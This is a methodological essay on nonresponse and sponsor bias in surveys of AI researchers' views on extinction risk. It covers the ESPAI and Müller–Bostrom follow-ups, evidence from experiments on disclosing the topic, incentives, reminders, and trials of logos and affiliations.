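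### The follow-up of 28 non-respondents

Dreyfus's reply led Müller and Bostrom to ask what other non-respondents thought. They chose 28 at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and sent them personal emails urging them to answer and explaining that this would help to measure bias. They left out the participants in the conferences on general intelligence because they thought that group was already biased in the opposite direction. They also left out the Greek researchers because they couldn't tell which of them had responded.

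Three of the initial non-respondents answered, one from the conference and two from the most-cited authors. Müller and Bostrom compared the dates these three expected for human-level machines with their groups' earlier answers. The two from the most-cited group gave dates earlier than both the mean and the median of their group. The conference participant's dates were earlier than the group's mean but later than its median. Müller and Bostrom say the sample is too small for confident judgment, but they report no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates.

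Even that cautious reading is a little generous. A few respondents who name a year centuries away pull the mean far into the future, so almost any answer can fall below it. For the year by which such machines would be 90% likely to exist, the conference participant's answer was two years earlier than the mean but 169 years later than the median. Müller and Bostrom's headline dates are medians, and compared with the medians, one of the three answers pointed in the direction they were worried about.

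Three answers would be weak evidence even if they had agreed. If half of all non-respondents were sceptics like Dreyfus, three people picked at random would still include no sceptic one time in eight. If a quarter were sceptics, that would happen about two times in five. The three were not a random sample either, because they were the only ones of the 28 who gave in to pressure. Someone who objects to a questionnaire on principle is harder to persuade than someone who forgot about it, so the follow-up was most likely to miss the people it was meant to find. It also compared only dates. A person can expect human-level machines in 2040 and still think them harmless, so even three hundred answers would leave the question about risk open.

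### Twelve reasons for declining

The 2024 ESPAI received no response from nearly 18,000 addresses, and only twelve of these non-respondents used its link to explain why they declined. One declined partly because they expected such research to lead to advocacy for slowing AI, and another partly because they expected it to lead to neglect of systemic problems.

These objections come from people with different views of AI. A person who doesn't want AI slowed down may be enthusiastic about the technology, while a person who wants more attention for systemic problems may think it is already doing serious damage. Both seem to have expected the results to help people who worry about long-term risk, which fits the critics' account of avoidance. We can't tell from either objection what probability the person would have given to the extremely bad outcome. Someone can believe the chance is 5% and still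 think publishing the figure does more harm than good.

AI Impacts reads the replies as suggesting that opinion could account for about 10% of non-respondents, and thinks even this unlikely. The data can't support a figure that definite. Even if the twelve people who replied were a random sample, which they are not, finding two objectors among them would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 2% and 48%. People with an objection have a reason to click on the link and state it, while people who are too busy are unlikely to stop and say so, which would make objectors look more common than they are. But people who distrust the organisers may not want to help them by giving reasons, which would make objectors look rarer.

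If the 10% figure were right, there would be about 1,800 objectors, almost as many as the 2,052 people who responded. AI Impacts says that even then the effect on the results would be small, but gives no calculation.

### Few specialists and few refusals

AI Impacts accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, but argues that there are too few of them to affect the results much. When asked how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only 10.3% of respondents chose the highest answer, "a great deal", which described the subject as a particular interest of theirs. That group should include nearly everyone who works on existential risk from AI, as well as people who don't, so specialists are probably less than a tenth of the sample.

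This is good evidence against the claim that most respondents came from the AI safety community, but it is weaker evidence against the broader claim that concern about AI risk makes people more likely to answer, because researchers can be concerned without being specialists. Someone who works on computer vision, occasionally reads about AI risk and finds it alarming may be somewhat more willing than a colleague to spend 15 minutes on a survey about the future of AI. AI Impacts can reply that the respondents who had thought least about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, which makes a strong effect of this kind less plausible. That reply doesn't address whether people who dismiss AI risk avoided the survey, since they may be missing from that group too.

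The other reply, that few people refuse because of their opinions, depends on being able to recognise such refusals. Dreyfus and Dietterich explained themselves, but most people delete the email and say nothing. Even a stated reason can mislead. AI Impacts admits, in discussing the twelve replies, that a person who has no time for the survey might have found some if they had been more concerned. The same might be true of Margaret Mitchell, who explained that she ignores strangers who ask her for more work. In leverage-saliency theory, the time required discourages almost everybody from answering, and concern about AI may outweigh it for some of them. Opinion could then affect who answers even if nobody had ever refused because of it, and even a complete count of objectors would not detect this.

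## What experiments show about naming the subject

An experiment can detect influences that people don't mention when they explain why they did or didn't answer a survey. If organisers randomly split one list in half and send each half a different description of the same survey, the halves differ only by chance, so any difference in who answers that is too large to be chance must come from the description. The organisers need to compare the kinds of people who answer as well as the number.

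Groves, Presser and Dipko designed an experiment of this type for *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*. They used five survey topics, two incentive conditions, and samples from five populations with known characteristics related to the topics.

| Share who answer (invented figures) | Survey about schools | Survey about health care |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 60% | 50% |
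| Retired people | 45% | 55% |

An organiser who ran only the survey about schools would see teachers answering at a rate 15 points above retired people, and might attribute the whole gap to interest in the topic. An organiser who also ran the survey on a topic that concerns retired people would see that teachers' response rate is five points higher on average across the two surveys, and that each group's rate is ten points higher when the topic is its own.

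Another advantage of this design is that the researchers know everyone's connection to the topic before they send any requests, so they know it even for people who refuse. The organisers of an AI survey know where each person on their list has published, but not what that person thinks about extinction.

Groves, Presser and Dipko found that people interested in a survey's topic were more likely to respond. They had also predicted that offering money would narrow the gap in response rates between interested and uninterested people, and that this gap would distort the survey's main results. Those two predictions matter more for AI surveys but have weaker evidence. Groves and a larger group of colleagues tested similar predictions in further randomised experiments, reported in *Experiments in Producing Nonresponse Bias* (2006), and got mixed results.

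One would expect mixed results if people's interest in a subject is only loosely connected to their opinions about it. A survey about schools may attract both teachers who love their jobs and teachers who are about to quit. It would overstate the share of teachers in the population but could still describe their morale accurately. Similarly, a survey that attracts researchers interested in AI risk would overstate how much the field thinks about the subject, but it would overstate how worried the field is only if those researchers were also more worried than the rest.

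Interest in the topic also affects who keeps answering a repeated survey. *Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics* (2026) cites a 2014 study by Frankel and Hillygus, which found that members of political panel surveys were less likely to drop out if they were interested in politics. AI Impacts draws up a new invitation list for each round of ESPAI, so ESPAI is not a panel. But many of the same people publish at the same venues year after year, and those who enjoyed the questions the first time may be more willing to answer again.

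### Deciding from the subject line

A 1997 study by Tuten, cited in Keusch's *The role of topic interest and topic salience*, found that interest in the topic named in the subject line strongly influenced whether people opened an email or deleted it unread. Inboxes have changed a great deal since then, but people who get more email have even more reason to judge it by the subject line.

The timing of disclosure may matter as well as its wording. Everyone who gets the email in their inbox can react to a subject line about extinction, but only people who open the email and follow the link can react to the same words on the survey's first page. Those people have already shown some willingness to take part, so an experiment that varied only the first page could find a small effect even if the same words in the subject line would have a large one.

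Keusch also cites a survey by the market research company GfK Germany, in which 92% of 2,000 respondents called an interesting topic an important or very important reason to take part in a survey. This is limited support for an effect of topic on participation, because nearly anyone would agree that an interesting survey is better than a dull one. The respondents had also just taken part in a survey about surveys, a topic few people would find very interesting.

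### Naming a sensitive subject

An experiment that Singer published in 1978 is closer to the choice that AI Impacts faces. In a national face-to-face study, she varied what interviewers told people about the survey's content and its confidentiality, and whether they asked for a signature to document consent. Each interviewer used every version, so differences between interviewers could not explain the results. Asking for a signature lowered the response rate by about seven percentage points. Telling people about the sensitive content had no significant effect on the response rate.

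This null result is useful because the experiment did detect a moderate effect from the signature. The result suggests that organisers can sometimes be open about an awkward subject without losing many respondents, which weakens one practical argument for a neutral invitation. It is weaker evidence about self-selection, because the response rate would also have stayed the same if the information had attracted some people and put off an equal number of others.

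The setting was also very different. People may find it easier to agree to a doorstep interview and then skip a question than to refuse the interviewer face to face. A researcher who gets an email about extinction can quickly delete it without offending anyone.

More recent web studies suggest the opposite. In studies by Singer, Couper and others, members of an online panel read descriptions of imaginary surveys and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they would be to take part. The descriptions varied the topic (sexual behaviour, money, work or leisure), the risk that someone would link the answers to the respondent's name, and whether confidentiality was promised. The sponsor, length and payment stayed the same. People were much more willing to take part in surveys about work or leisure than about sex or money.

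The topic probably has a smaller effect in real requests, because a researcher who receives one invitation has nothing to compare it with. In the experiment, each person read eight descriptions, covering one sensitive topic and one that was not sensitive, so the contrast was easy to notice. Singer reports that this kind of comparison mattered for information about the risk of disclosure, which made a significant difference only when people saw several descriptions side by side or when the description also spelled out the harm that disclosure could cause.

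Sex and money are also sensitive topics because people who answer questions about them reveal private facts about themselves. An estimate of the probability of extinction is a professional judgment, which may be embarrassing if colleagues find out but is not private in the same way. The dismissive researchers in the previous section objected to the questions and to what others would do with the answers, and did not say that they feared exposure. We can learn little about such objections from experiments on private topics.

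Naming a sensitive subject can also change how well a promise of confidentiality works. In 1995, Singer and her colleagues reviewed 64 experiments on such promises. A strong promise improved the response rate or answer quality in 74% of the experiments with sensitive questions, 53% of those with a mixture, and about 35% of those with non-sensitive questions.

If an organiser compares a neutral invitation with one that names risk, and both make the same strong promise of anonymity, the promise may reassure people who read about extinction but puzzle people who read only about the future of AI. The comparison would still be fair, but its result would apply only to invitations with that promise. A short promise in both versions would probably interfere less.

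### Money and reminders

The idea that money matters most to people with no other reason to answer rests partly on the civic duty study in *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation*. Civic duty differs from interest in a topic, though the two should work similarly if the theory is right. The survey methodologist Tourangeau, in *Science and survey management*, cites that study for the cautious claim that larger incentives "may help recruit those who are not interested in the topic". That caution seems right given the mixed results of the 2006 experiments.

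This matters for ESPAI because the $50 payment is one of its main protections against self-selection by topic. The payment raised the response rate in AI Impacts' 2023 experiment, but it may have raised it by the same proportion among people interested and uninterested in the topic, which would leave the bias unchanged.

Reminders may help in the same way as money. Roose, Lievens and Waege (2007) found that follow-ups to a mail questionnaire had a larger effect on response among people who were less interested in the topic, after allowing for social and demographic characteristics. Their design was quasi-experimental, without full random assignment, so other differences between interested and uninterested people may explain part of the result. The questionnaire was also the second step of a two-step study, so the people who received it had probably cooperated once already.

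If AI researchers behave like this, the sample becomes more representative as the reminders go out. In an invented example with response rates roughly matching ESPAI's before and after the 2022 reminders, the more interested half of researchers would give the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and the other half would give it less.

| | Interested half | Other half | Response rate | Reported share giving at least 5% |
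|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reminders | 12% | 5% | 8.5% | 71% |
| After reminders | 20% | 14% | 17% | 59% |

Reminders raise the response rate by eight percentage points in the interested half and nine in the other half. There are as many late respondents as early ones, but they are split much more evenly between the two halves, so including them cuts the overstatement from 21 points to nine. In the earlier example, reminders doubled both groups' response rates and did not reduce the overstatement. The benefit therefore depends on whether reminders mainly reach people who were uninterested or people who were interested but busy.

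Tourangeau describes phase capacity, an idea Groves and Heeringa proposed in 2006. A phase is a period in which the organisers keep the same list, method of contact and way of recruiting people. As a phase goes on, each extra effort changes the results less, and eventually the organisers have to change the request to reach different people. On this view, four reminders about the same survey for the same payment belong to one phase. If the estimates stop moving after the third, this may mean only that everyone who would agree to this request has already answered.

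Tourangeau also warns against focusing effort on the people who seem easiest to persuade. An American survey of family life did something like this in its final phase, when it favoured areas with many remaining cases and with people who seemed relatively likely to respond. He thinks this could have made the sample less representative by adding more people like those who had already answered. AI Impacts avoids this problem to the extent that it sends everyone the same reminders.

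However, people who answer only for money or after several reminders may answer less carefully. *Respondents’ Preferred Survey Topics* notes that interest in the topic is related both to whether people take part and to how they think through their answers. A researcher who has never considered extinction and wants the $50 may type 5% because it seems like a reasonable small number. Persuading that researcher to take part reduces nonresponse bias but may add an answer given little thought.

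### When a different sample changes the results

In 2008, Groves and Peytcheva compiled the largest collection of evidence on nonresponse bias, with 959 estimates from 59 studies. Brick and Tourangeau reanalysed the data in 2017, leaving out four estimates that looked problematic. Tourangeau explains that they measured most of the biases as relative bias, which is the difference between the respondents' result and the full sample's result, divided by the full sample's result. If the true share is 50% and the respondents' share is 60%, the relative bias is 20%, the same as if the shares were 5% and 6%.

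Surveys with higher response rates tended to have smaller biases, but the connection for individual estimates was weak. The correlation between response rate and relative bias was −0.19 for all estimates and −0.26 for proportions. When Brick and Tourangeau measured the bias in proportions as a difference in percentage points, the correlation was −0.32. Response rate therefore accounted for about 4% to 10% of the variation in bias. Knowing that one survey had a response rate of 15% and another had 30% would be little help in guessing which had the more accurate result on a particular question.

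The correlation between response rate and bias was stronger, between −0.40 and −0.55, when Brick and Tourangeau averaged the biases within each study and gave more weight to studies with more estimates. A low response rate therefore suggests that a survey's estimates are more biased on average, but it is a poor guide to the bias in any single estimate.

Brick and Tourangeau also asked how much of the variation in bias lay between surveys and how much lay between questions in the same survey. Tourangeau uses a version of the bias formula that makes the distinction clear:

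**nonresponse bias ≈ (spread of *p* × spread of *y* × correlation of *p* and *y*) ÷ mean of *p***

As before, *p* is a person's response propensity and *y* is their answer. Spread means the standard deviation. The top line is another way of writing the covariance. The mean and spread of *p* are the same for every question in a survey, but the spread of *y* and its correlation with *p* vary by question.

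In one analysis, differences between surveys accounted for 21% to 40% of the variation in bias. The remaining 60% to 79% was within surveys, though some of that must be chance, because small studies measure bias imprecisely. A survey can therefore be accurate on most questions and badly wrong on one. AI Impacts' checks on sex, region and seniority are reassuring about those characteristics, but they can't rule out a strong correlation between willingness to respond and opinions on extinction.

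The formula also suggests that a neutral invitation may move some of the bias from the risk figures to the forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. The questions most at risk of bias are those most closely related to people's reasons for answering. If an invitation promises a survey on "the future of AI progress", these are probably the questions about when machines will reach various milestones, since people who find AI progress exciting may expect it to be faster. Opinions on extinction are less directly related to that interest, but the extinction question would be most at risk if the invitation promised a survey on extinction.

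There is a limit to how far any of this evidence applies to opinions. To calculate a bias, researchers need the full sample's result, so they must know or estimate something about the people who didn't respond. They can sometimes look up a nonrespondent's age or voting record, but not that person's estimate of the chance of human extinction. A collection of bias estimates is therefore likely to cover more facts found in records than opinions like those ESPAI reports.

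### Why AI researchers are a different case

The populations in Groves, Presser and Dipko's experiment had connections to different topics, but everyone on ESPAI's list has a professional connection to AI. The word "AI" in an invitation should therefore do little to separate interested recipients from uninterested ones. The word "future" may do more, because some researchers like to think about where the field is heading while others care mainly about getting their current method to work.

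This selection affects the risk figures only if people interested in the future of AI also have different opinions on risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40% of researchers are interested in the future of AI and 21% of them respond, compared with 11% of the other researchers. The overall response rate is then 15%, and interested researchers make up 56% of respondents. Suppose also that 59% of interested researchers would give the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 44% of the others. The true share is then 50%, and the survey result is just over 52%.

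In this example, interested researchers are nearly twice as likely to respond, but the result is off by only about two points. In the earlier example, where opinion itself affected participation, response rates of 18% and 12% were enough to produce an error of ten points. The indirect effect is smaller because many researchers are interested but not worried, or worried but not especially interested.

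The bias can still be large if interest and opinion are closely related. If 75% of the interested researchers would answer at least 5%, compared with a third of the others, the survey would report almost 57% when the true share is 50%. A split that wide within one profession would be striking but possible.

The best argument for the neutral invitation is that its appeal only has to be mostly unrelated to people's opinion on extinction. It doesn't have to appeal equally to everyone, which no description could do. The critics' best reply is that many recipients guess the real subject anyway. If so, their opinion on extinction directly affects whether they respond, and the larger error is possible again.

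The existing experiments don't show which of these positions is right. Most of them studied students, panel members or the general public, and their topics were ones that involve some people personally much more than others. AI researchers may be more sensitive to the description than the public is, because they know the debates and the people in them. Or they may be less sensitive, because a request that takes 15 minutes and pays $50 looks much the same to a busy person whatever its subject.

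No published survey of AI researchers appears to have randomly assigned some people an invitation that mentions risk and others one that doesn't. The closest attempts, AI Impacts' payment experiment in 2023 and Grace's informal changes to the message in 2022, did not test this. It is therefore unknown whether mentioning risk in the invitation would change the risk figures for this population.

### Whether "the future of AI" is still neutral in 2026

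A phrase that leaves out a survey's subject is neutral only if readers don't strongly associate it with that subject. In 2016, a machine-learning researcher who read about a survey on "the future of AI" might have expected questions about robots, jobs or self-driving cars. In 2026, with AI risk regularly in the headlines, the same researcher may well expect questions about catastrophe. This is an inference, since no experiment seems to have tested it.

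The organisers control how prominent the subject is (its "saliency" in leverage-saliency theory) in the email, but not in the recipient's mind. Like the students in Singer's experiments, recipients can guess at the questions from other cues, such as news coverage and ESPAI's own publicity. A researcher who remembers a headline about the last round can guess the next round's questions from the survey's name alone.

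Greater publicity doesn't necessarily make the sample more biased. It may have made the subject more respectable as well as better known. A researcher who would have found a question about extinction embarrassing in 2016 may find it ordinary now, and may even want to answer it. If so, the subject's leverage has changed along with its prominence, and fewer people could be avoiding the survey even though more recognize its subject. The opposite is also possible, since a more public and political debate can give people on both sides stronger feelings about a survey that feeds into it.

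A broader phrase might be more neutral. Dreksler and colleagues told recipients only that their survey was about AI, which doesn't direct attention to long-run outcomes as "the future of AI" does. But a vaguer phrase also describes a questionnaire about the future less accurately and gives people less reason to open it.

The loss of neutrality would also complicate any experiment that AI Impacts ran now. Suppose it sent a neutral invitation to half of its list and one that mentioned extinction to the other half, and respondents in both groups gave the same answers about risk. This could mean that opinion on risk has no effect on who takes part, but it could equally mean that both halves expected questions about extinction, so opinion affected participation in both to the same degree. To tell these explanations apart, the organisers could copy a step from the student experiments by showing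 the neutral invitation to a separate random group of researchers and asking what questions they would expect. If few mentioned risk or extinction, matching results would be good evidence for the organisers' position. If most did, the two invitations would have told researchers much the same thing.

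## Whether the sponsor's reputation attracts or deters researchers

Some recipients of an email about "the future of AI" may react more to the sender than to the wording. A survey's sponsor, meaning whoever appears to run it or pay for it, can affect participation in three ways. The sponsor's name may reveal the subject, because a researcher who gets a vague email from an institute devoted to extinction risks can guess what the questions will be. It may suggest an agenda that some recipients want to support and others don't. It may also make the request more or less credible; for example, an unexpected offer of $50 looks less like a fraud when it comes from a famous university.

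A sponsor's credibility probably matters about equally to researchers who worry about AI and those who don't. If so, a trusted sponsor raises the response rate without favouring either side. Clues about the survey's subject or agenda are riskier because they are likely to attract one side and put off the other.

### What the names suggest

According to Grace and colleagues, the 2023 ESPAI emails gave some of the organisers' names and three affiliations: the University of Oxford, AI Impacts and the University of Bonn. In 2022, Katja Grace had also tried the names of two organisations with a much clearer position on AI risk, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, has argued for two decades that AI smarter than people could wipe out humanity. FHI, a research centre at Oxford led by Nick Bostrom, studied threats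 to human survival until it closed in April 2024.

The associations in this table are guesses based on what each organisation does, since nobody seems to have asked recipients.

| Name in the email | What it might suggest to someone who knows it | What it might suggest to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Warnings of extinction | An ordinary computer science laboratory |
| FHI | Bostrom and his book *Superintelligence* | Big questions about the distant future |
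| AI Impacts | Earlier rounds of this survey, and concern about AI risk | Research on how AI affects society |
| University of Oxford | Academic prestige, perhaps also FHI | Very few AI researchers don't know it |
| University of Bonn | A German university with no obvious position on AI risk | Much the same |

MIRI's name sounds neutral, so only people who already know the organisation can infer an agenda from it, while FHI's name hints at the subject even to people who don't know FHI. In 2025 MIRI's founder and its president published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so a MIRI logo would probably mean more to recipients now than in 2022.

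Some recipients may also wonder who funds the survey. AI Impacts argues that it has little reason to please its funders, because money for this kind of work has been easy to find and much of it is paid to respondents to reduce nonresponse bias. This is a sensible answer to the charge that the organisers slant the survey, but funding could still affect participation, because recipients act on what they suspect, whether or not they are right.

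### How many recipients recognise the organisers

A sponsor's reputation can only influence researchers who have heard of the sponsor, and there is little direct evidence on how many AI researchers know the organisers. AI Impacts reports that four respondents in the 2024 round mentioned "Katja" in their written comments, and two of them said they were familiar with her. Katja Grace adds that she usually recognises a very small fraction of the names, and that friends sometimes mention having taken the survey.

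Four of the 2,052 respondents, about 0.2%, wrote that they knew of Grace. The true share must be at least somewhat higher, since few people who knew of her would have had any reason to mention it. If one in fifty did, about 200 respondents knew of her, or a tenth of the total. The number of names Grace recognises doesn't help much either, because many people can know of a survey's organiser without the organiser knowing them. Researchers who recognised her name and deleted the email left no comments. A closing question about whether respondents had heard of the organisers before would at least give the share among those who took part.

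AI Impacts also points to the 2016 round. Grace thinks MIRI was substantially less famous then and AI Impacts was "extremely non-famous", yet the median probability of the extremely bad outcome was 5%, the same as in 2022 and 2023. The response rate was also somewhat higher in 2016. So the organisers didn't need a reputation to get the headline figure of 5%.

The unchanged median is weaker evidence against the claim that the sponsor's reputation now inflates the results, because the median can stay the same while respondents' opinions change a great deal. Grace and colleagues report that the median probability given to the extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Because many people answer in round numbers, a change in who takes part could also shift that share by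 ten percentage points without affecting the median.

Another argument against the idea that recognition attracted worried researchers is that the groups who probably know the organisers best did not look the most worried. AI Impacts expects more recognition among people who took their first degree in the United States than among those who took it in Europe or Asia, and probably more in industry than in academia. On the questions about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was 10% for people who had studied in Asia and 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe. It was 5% in both industry and academia.

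This makes it hard to attribute the headline figure to recognition, though the inference relies on a guess about who knows the organisers. Researchers educated in Asia may really be more worried, which would hide a modest effect of recognition among Americans. Recognition may also put people off. Researchers in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, as one would expect if they knew the organisers better and liked them less. But company rules, lack of time and higher salaries could explain the gap just as well.

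### The 2022 trial of logos and affiliations

Grace's trial in 2022 is the only known attempt to vary the sponsor's name in a survey of AI researchers. She sent invitations with different combinations of Oxford, FHI, MIRI and AI Impacts, or with no organisation. AI Impacts reports that the combinations of logos all drew response rates of 8–9% before the reminders. Response rates varied more across the stated affiliations. Oxford alone did especially well and Oxford with FHI did especially badly, but Grace could make sense of the differences only as noise.

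She sent small batches, changed other parts of the message too, and concentrated on the versions that seemed promising so far. She concludes only that she would probably have noticed if the MIRI or AI Impacts logo had notably encouraged people to take part.

A version that does well in its small first batch may just have been lucky, in which case its later batches will tend to do less well. But favouring promising versions leaves those that start badly with few further invitations, so an unlucky start never gets corrected. Batches sent on different days also differ for reasons unrelated to logos, such as weekends and conference deadlines.

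The affiliation results may also reflect a real effect. If Oxford's name lends credibility and FHI's name suggests an agenda, Oxford alone should do well, and adding FHI should lower the response rate. Grace describes that pattern for those two versions. It is poor evidence for the theory, because in a batch of 200 invitations with a true response rate of 8.5%, chance alone will often produce anything from about 5% to 12%. With several versions in the trial, one was bound to come first and another last. But the trial is also too noisy to rule the theory out.

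AI Impacts has published no estimate of how small a difference the trial could have detected. The calculation below is not theirs. It applies the standard formula for comparing two percentages, using a 5% risk of a false alarm (the 1.96) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the 0.84), to response rates of 8% and 9%:

**invitations per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.09 × 0.91) ÷ (0.09 − 0.08)² ≈ 12,200**

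The 2022 survey went to about 4,300 people, of whom 738 (17%) responded. Comparing just two versions would have needed more than five times as many people as were contacted. If the average response rate were 8.5%, the same formula gives the smallest difference that trials of other sizes would detect 80% of the time.

| Invitations per version | Smallest difference usually detected |
|---|---|
| 200 | 8 points |
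| 430 (ten equal versions of the 2022 mailing) | 5 points |
| 2,170 (two equal versions of the 2022 mailing) | 2.4 points |
| 12,200 | 1 point |

Grace's conclusion holds for very large effects. If a logo had doubled the response rate, she would probably have noticed even in fairly small batches. She could easily have missed an increase from 8% to 10%, which would have meant a quarter more responses at that stage.

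Even a much larger trial could miss the effect that matters most, because the sponsor can change who responds without changing the response rate. Suppose half of all researchers would give the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 8.5% of each half answer an email with no logo. Suppose also that a MIRI logo attracts some worried researchers and deters some dismissive ones, so that 12% of the first half and 5% of the second answer. The overall response rate is still 8.5%, but the share of respondents giving at least a 5% chance rises from 50% to 71%.

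The organisers could look for such a swap by comparing the answers of people who received different versions. In 2022, 559 people answered the question that included the extremely bad outcome. If half had received each version, the comparison would usually have detected a difference of about 12 points in the share giving that outcome at least a 5% chance. It would detect the 21-point swap in the example but could miss a 10-point one. AI Impacts describes only the response rates.

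One of the organisers was more pessimistic, writing in an online discussion of the 2022 results that they had no data on selection bias and could see no good way to measure it. Another participant suggested looking up the characteristics of nonrespondents and checking whether the ones that predict nonresponse also go with particular opinions. The organiser agreed, but said their doubt had been about measuring the bias from a single element, such as the MIRI logo, the Oxford logo or a choice of words.

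The participant's suggestion is useful, and the organisers made such a comparison in 2023. But it can't show the effect of a logo, because two researchers of the same age, sex and region can react to MIRI in opposite ways. Random assignment can show it, so the organiser gave up too early. The organiser was right to be pessimistic on two narrower points. Comparing logos can't measure bias that is present in every version, including the one without a logo. And if answers differ between versions, the organisers can't tell whether the logo changed who took part or what the same people said, unless they knew people's opinions before sending the invitation.

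### Effects on response rates

Tourangeau, Groves and colleagues, in *The Presentation of a Web Survey, Nonresponse and Measurement Error* (2009), solved that problem by running two surveys. In the first, run under the University of Michigan's name, 3,000 members of two online panels gave their views on gun control and rated twelve organisations. A month later, the researchers invited all 3,000 to a second survey without saying it was connected to the first. Each invitation named one of three fictitious sponsors, chosen at random: the National Coalition of Gun Owners, the National Coalition for Victims of Gun Violence, or the neutral-sounding National Center for the Study of Crime.

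The response rates were 66.0% for the gun owners, 68.2% for the victims' group and 68.0% for the crime centre, and the differences were well within what chance would produce. This is reassuring for ESPAI, since the first two sponsors' names make it clear that each has taken a side in a bitter dispute. But with about 1,000 people per sponsor, the experiment would often have missed a gap of less than six points. A six-point gap is small relative to a 67% response rate, but in a survey that only 15% of people answer, it is enough to produce the ten-point bias in the earlier worked example.

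Panel members are also unusual because they sign up to take surveys and receive rewards for them, and these members had all completed one a month before. Their habits predicted participation far better than the sponsor did. Members of five or more panels were much more likely to respond, as were members of the panel that gave a guaranteed reward for each survey. An AI researcher who gets an unexpected email has no such habit and may pay more attention to who sent it.

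In other settings, the sponsor only sometimes affects response. *The effect of reassured anonymity and sponsor on mail survey response rate* (1996) found that sponsorship influenced whether business people returned a questionnaire. *The Effectiveness of University Sponsorship in Increasing Survey Response Rate* (Carrillat, Ladik and Solomon, 2007) found a higher response to a university's mail survey in its home city than in out-of-state cities, though from only 165 questionnaires. If local ties matter, Bonn's name might raise response most among researchers in Germany, whatever they think of AI risk.

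The study population most like ESPAI's was at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Sponsor Prominence and Responses Patterns to an Online Survey*, Klofstad, Boulianne and Basson (2010) asked faculty, staff and students about campus transport on behalf of either the transport department or the university's survey centre. The sponsor's prominence did not significantly affect the response rate, but it did affect how many people opened the survey and left before finishing (break-off). A transport department has an obvious interest in the subject, but few academics feel as strongly about one as some AI researchers do about MIRI.

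Experiments that ask people how willing they would be to answer tend to make reputation look important. NeoAcademic's *Survey Provider and Sponsor Reputation Influence Survey Participation* (2012) describes three of them, with 100, 100 and 200 participants in China. Each participant looked at several surveys, some from well-known Chinese companies and some from invented ones, and rated their willingness to take each. As the article points out, this compares a good reputation with none. That may resemble the contrast between Oxford and AI Impacts in 2016, but it doesn't show how people react to an organisation they know and dislike. As in the studies of imaginary surveys on sex and leisure, comparing the options side by side may also exaggerate the effect.

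### Effects on who answers

Tourangeau and colleagues also used the gun experiment to test whether each sponsor attracted its own supporters, and found no clear evidence that it did. People who had rated their assigned sponsor highly a month earlier were not significantly more likely to respond. Using answers from the first survey, the researchers compared people who did and didn't answer the second on six items, including gun ownership, support for gun control and political views. Ten comparisons showed significant differences, but only four did after the researchers adjusted for age, race and education, and they expected 2.7 by chance alone. In one of the four, with the gun owners as the named sponsor, 42% of respondents called themselves political moderates, compared with 52% of non-respondents. Support for gun control was nearly the same in both groups under every sponsor.

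In *Support for the Survey Sponsor and Nonresponse Bias*, Groves, Presser and colleagues (2012) mailed a survey to people whose level of support for the March of Dimes, an American charity for the health of mothers and babies, was already known. Each letter named either the charity or the University of Michigan as the sponsor. The response rate was higher when the university was named. Supporters of the charity were more likely to answer than other people, by the same extent under both names, so both samples overrepresented them. The resulting bias was larger when the charity was the sponsor.

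A gap of the same size between two groups' response rates causes less bias when more people answer, as in the earlier example of a payment that raised both rates equally. This may be why the university's sample was less biased, though Groves and colleagues warn that the strength of the link between support and nonresponse was not a good predictor of the size of the bias.

In the experiment, putting a university's name on the survey improved the sample, which supports the ESPAI organisers' use of Oxford and Bonn. But supporters of the cause still answered more readily than others. They may be more interested in the questions or more willing to help strangers, whoever signs the letter. By analogy, removing every reference to MIRI from an invitation might leave much of the self-selection in place. A trial that found no difference between logos would be consistent with that.

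The two experiments' results may differ because the March of Dimes was a real charity with supporters, while the gun groups were invented, so nobody could have had a history with them. AI Impacts and MIRI are also real, and some recipients have read their work or argued with their staff. However, Tourangeau, Presser and Sun (2014) note in *The Impact of Partisan Sponsorship on Political Surveys* that recent research has often found quite modest effects from revealing a survey's topic or sponsor, although people widely expect large biases.

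### Effects on the answers

A sponsor can also change what people say once they have agreed to take part. In the gun experiment, Tourangeau and colleagues compared the same people's answers in the two surveys. When either advocacy group was the sponsor, people who had been relatively favourable to gun control seemed to become more favourable, and those who had been less favourable seemed to become even less so. The effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it may be due to chance.

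Two earlier studies found stronger results. Norenzayan and Schwarz (1999) asked students to explain why people had committed mass murders. Students gave explanations based on the murderers' personalities when the questionnaire's letterhead read "Institute of Personality Research", and on the murderers' circumstances when it read "Institute of Social Research". Galesic and Tourangeau (2007) asked people about situations at work, naming the sponsor as either a group called Women Against Sexual Harassment or a neutral institute, and changed the title of that section of the survey to match. People who saw the first name said the situations would bother them more and thought all of them, including some fairly innocuous ones, more likely to be harassment.

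The likely explanation is that people use the sponsor to work out what an ambiguous question means and what sort of answer would be useful. The choice of sponsor seems to matter less when the sponsors' apparent aims are more alike. *Should we worry about sponsorship-induced bias in online political science surveys?* (2019) compared a university with a marketing firm and found no evidence that the sponsor affected response quality. *The impact of academic sponsorship on Web survey dropout and item non-response* compared more and less prominent university branding. In one of its two studies, people who saw more of the branding skipped more questions, but the other, with 159 participants, didn't replicate this.

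ESPAI's questions leave a lot open to interpretation. "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" could include a permanent dictatorship or a ruined economy, but someone who has just seen FHI's name may think only of extinction and give a lower figure. Or they may assume that the organisers take catastrophe seriously and give a higher one, out of politeness or because the idea now seems more respectable. A researcher who dislikes FHI may type zero in protest. No experiment has tested which of these reactions is most common among AI researchers.

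The organisers could use two experiments to estimate how much the sponsor's name changes who takes part. In the first, everyone would get the same email, and the survey's first page would name an organisation chosen at random for each person. If few people left at that point, any difference in the risk figures between organisations would come from how people answered, not from who took part. In the second, the email itself would name the organisation, so the difference could come from both. Subtracting the first difference from the second would give a rough estimate of the sponsor's effect on who takes part.

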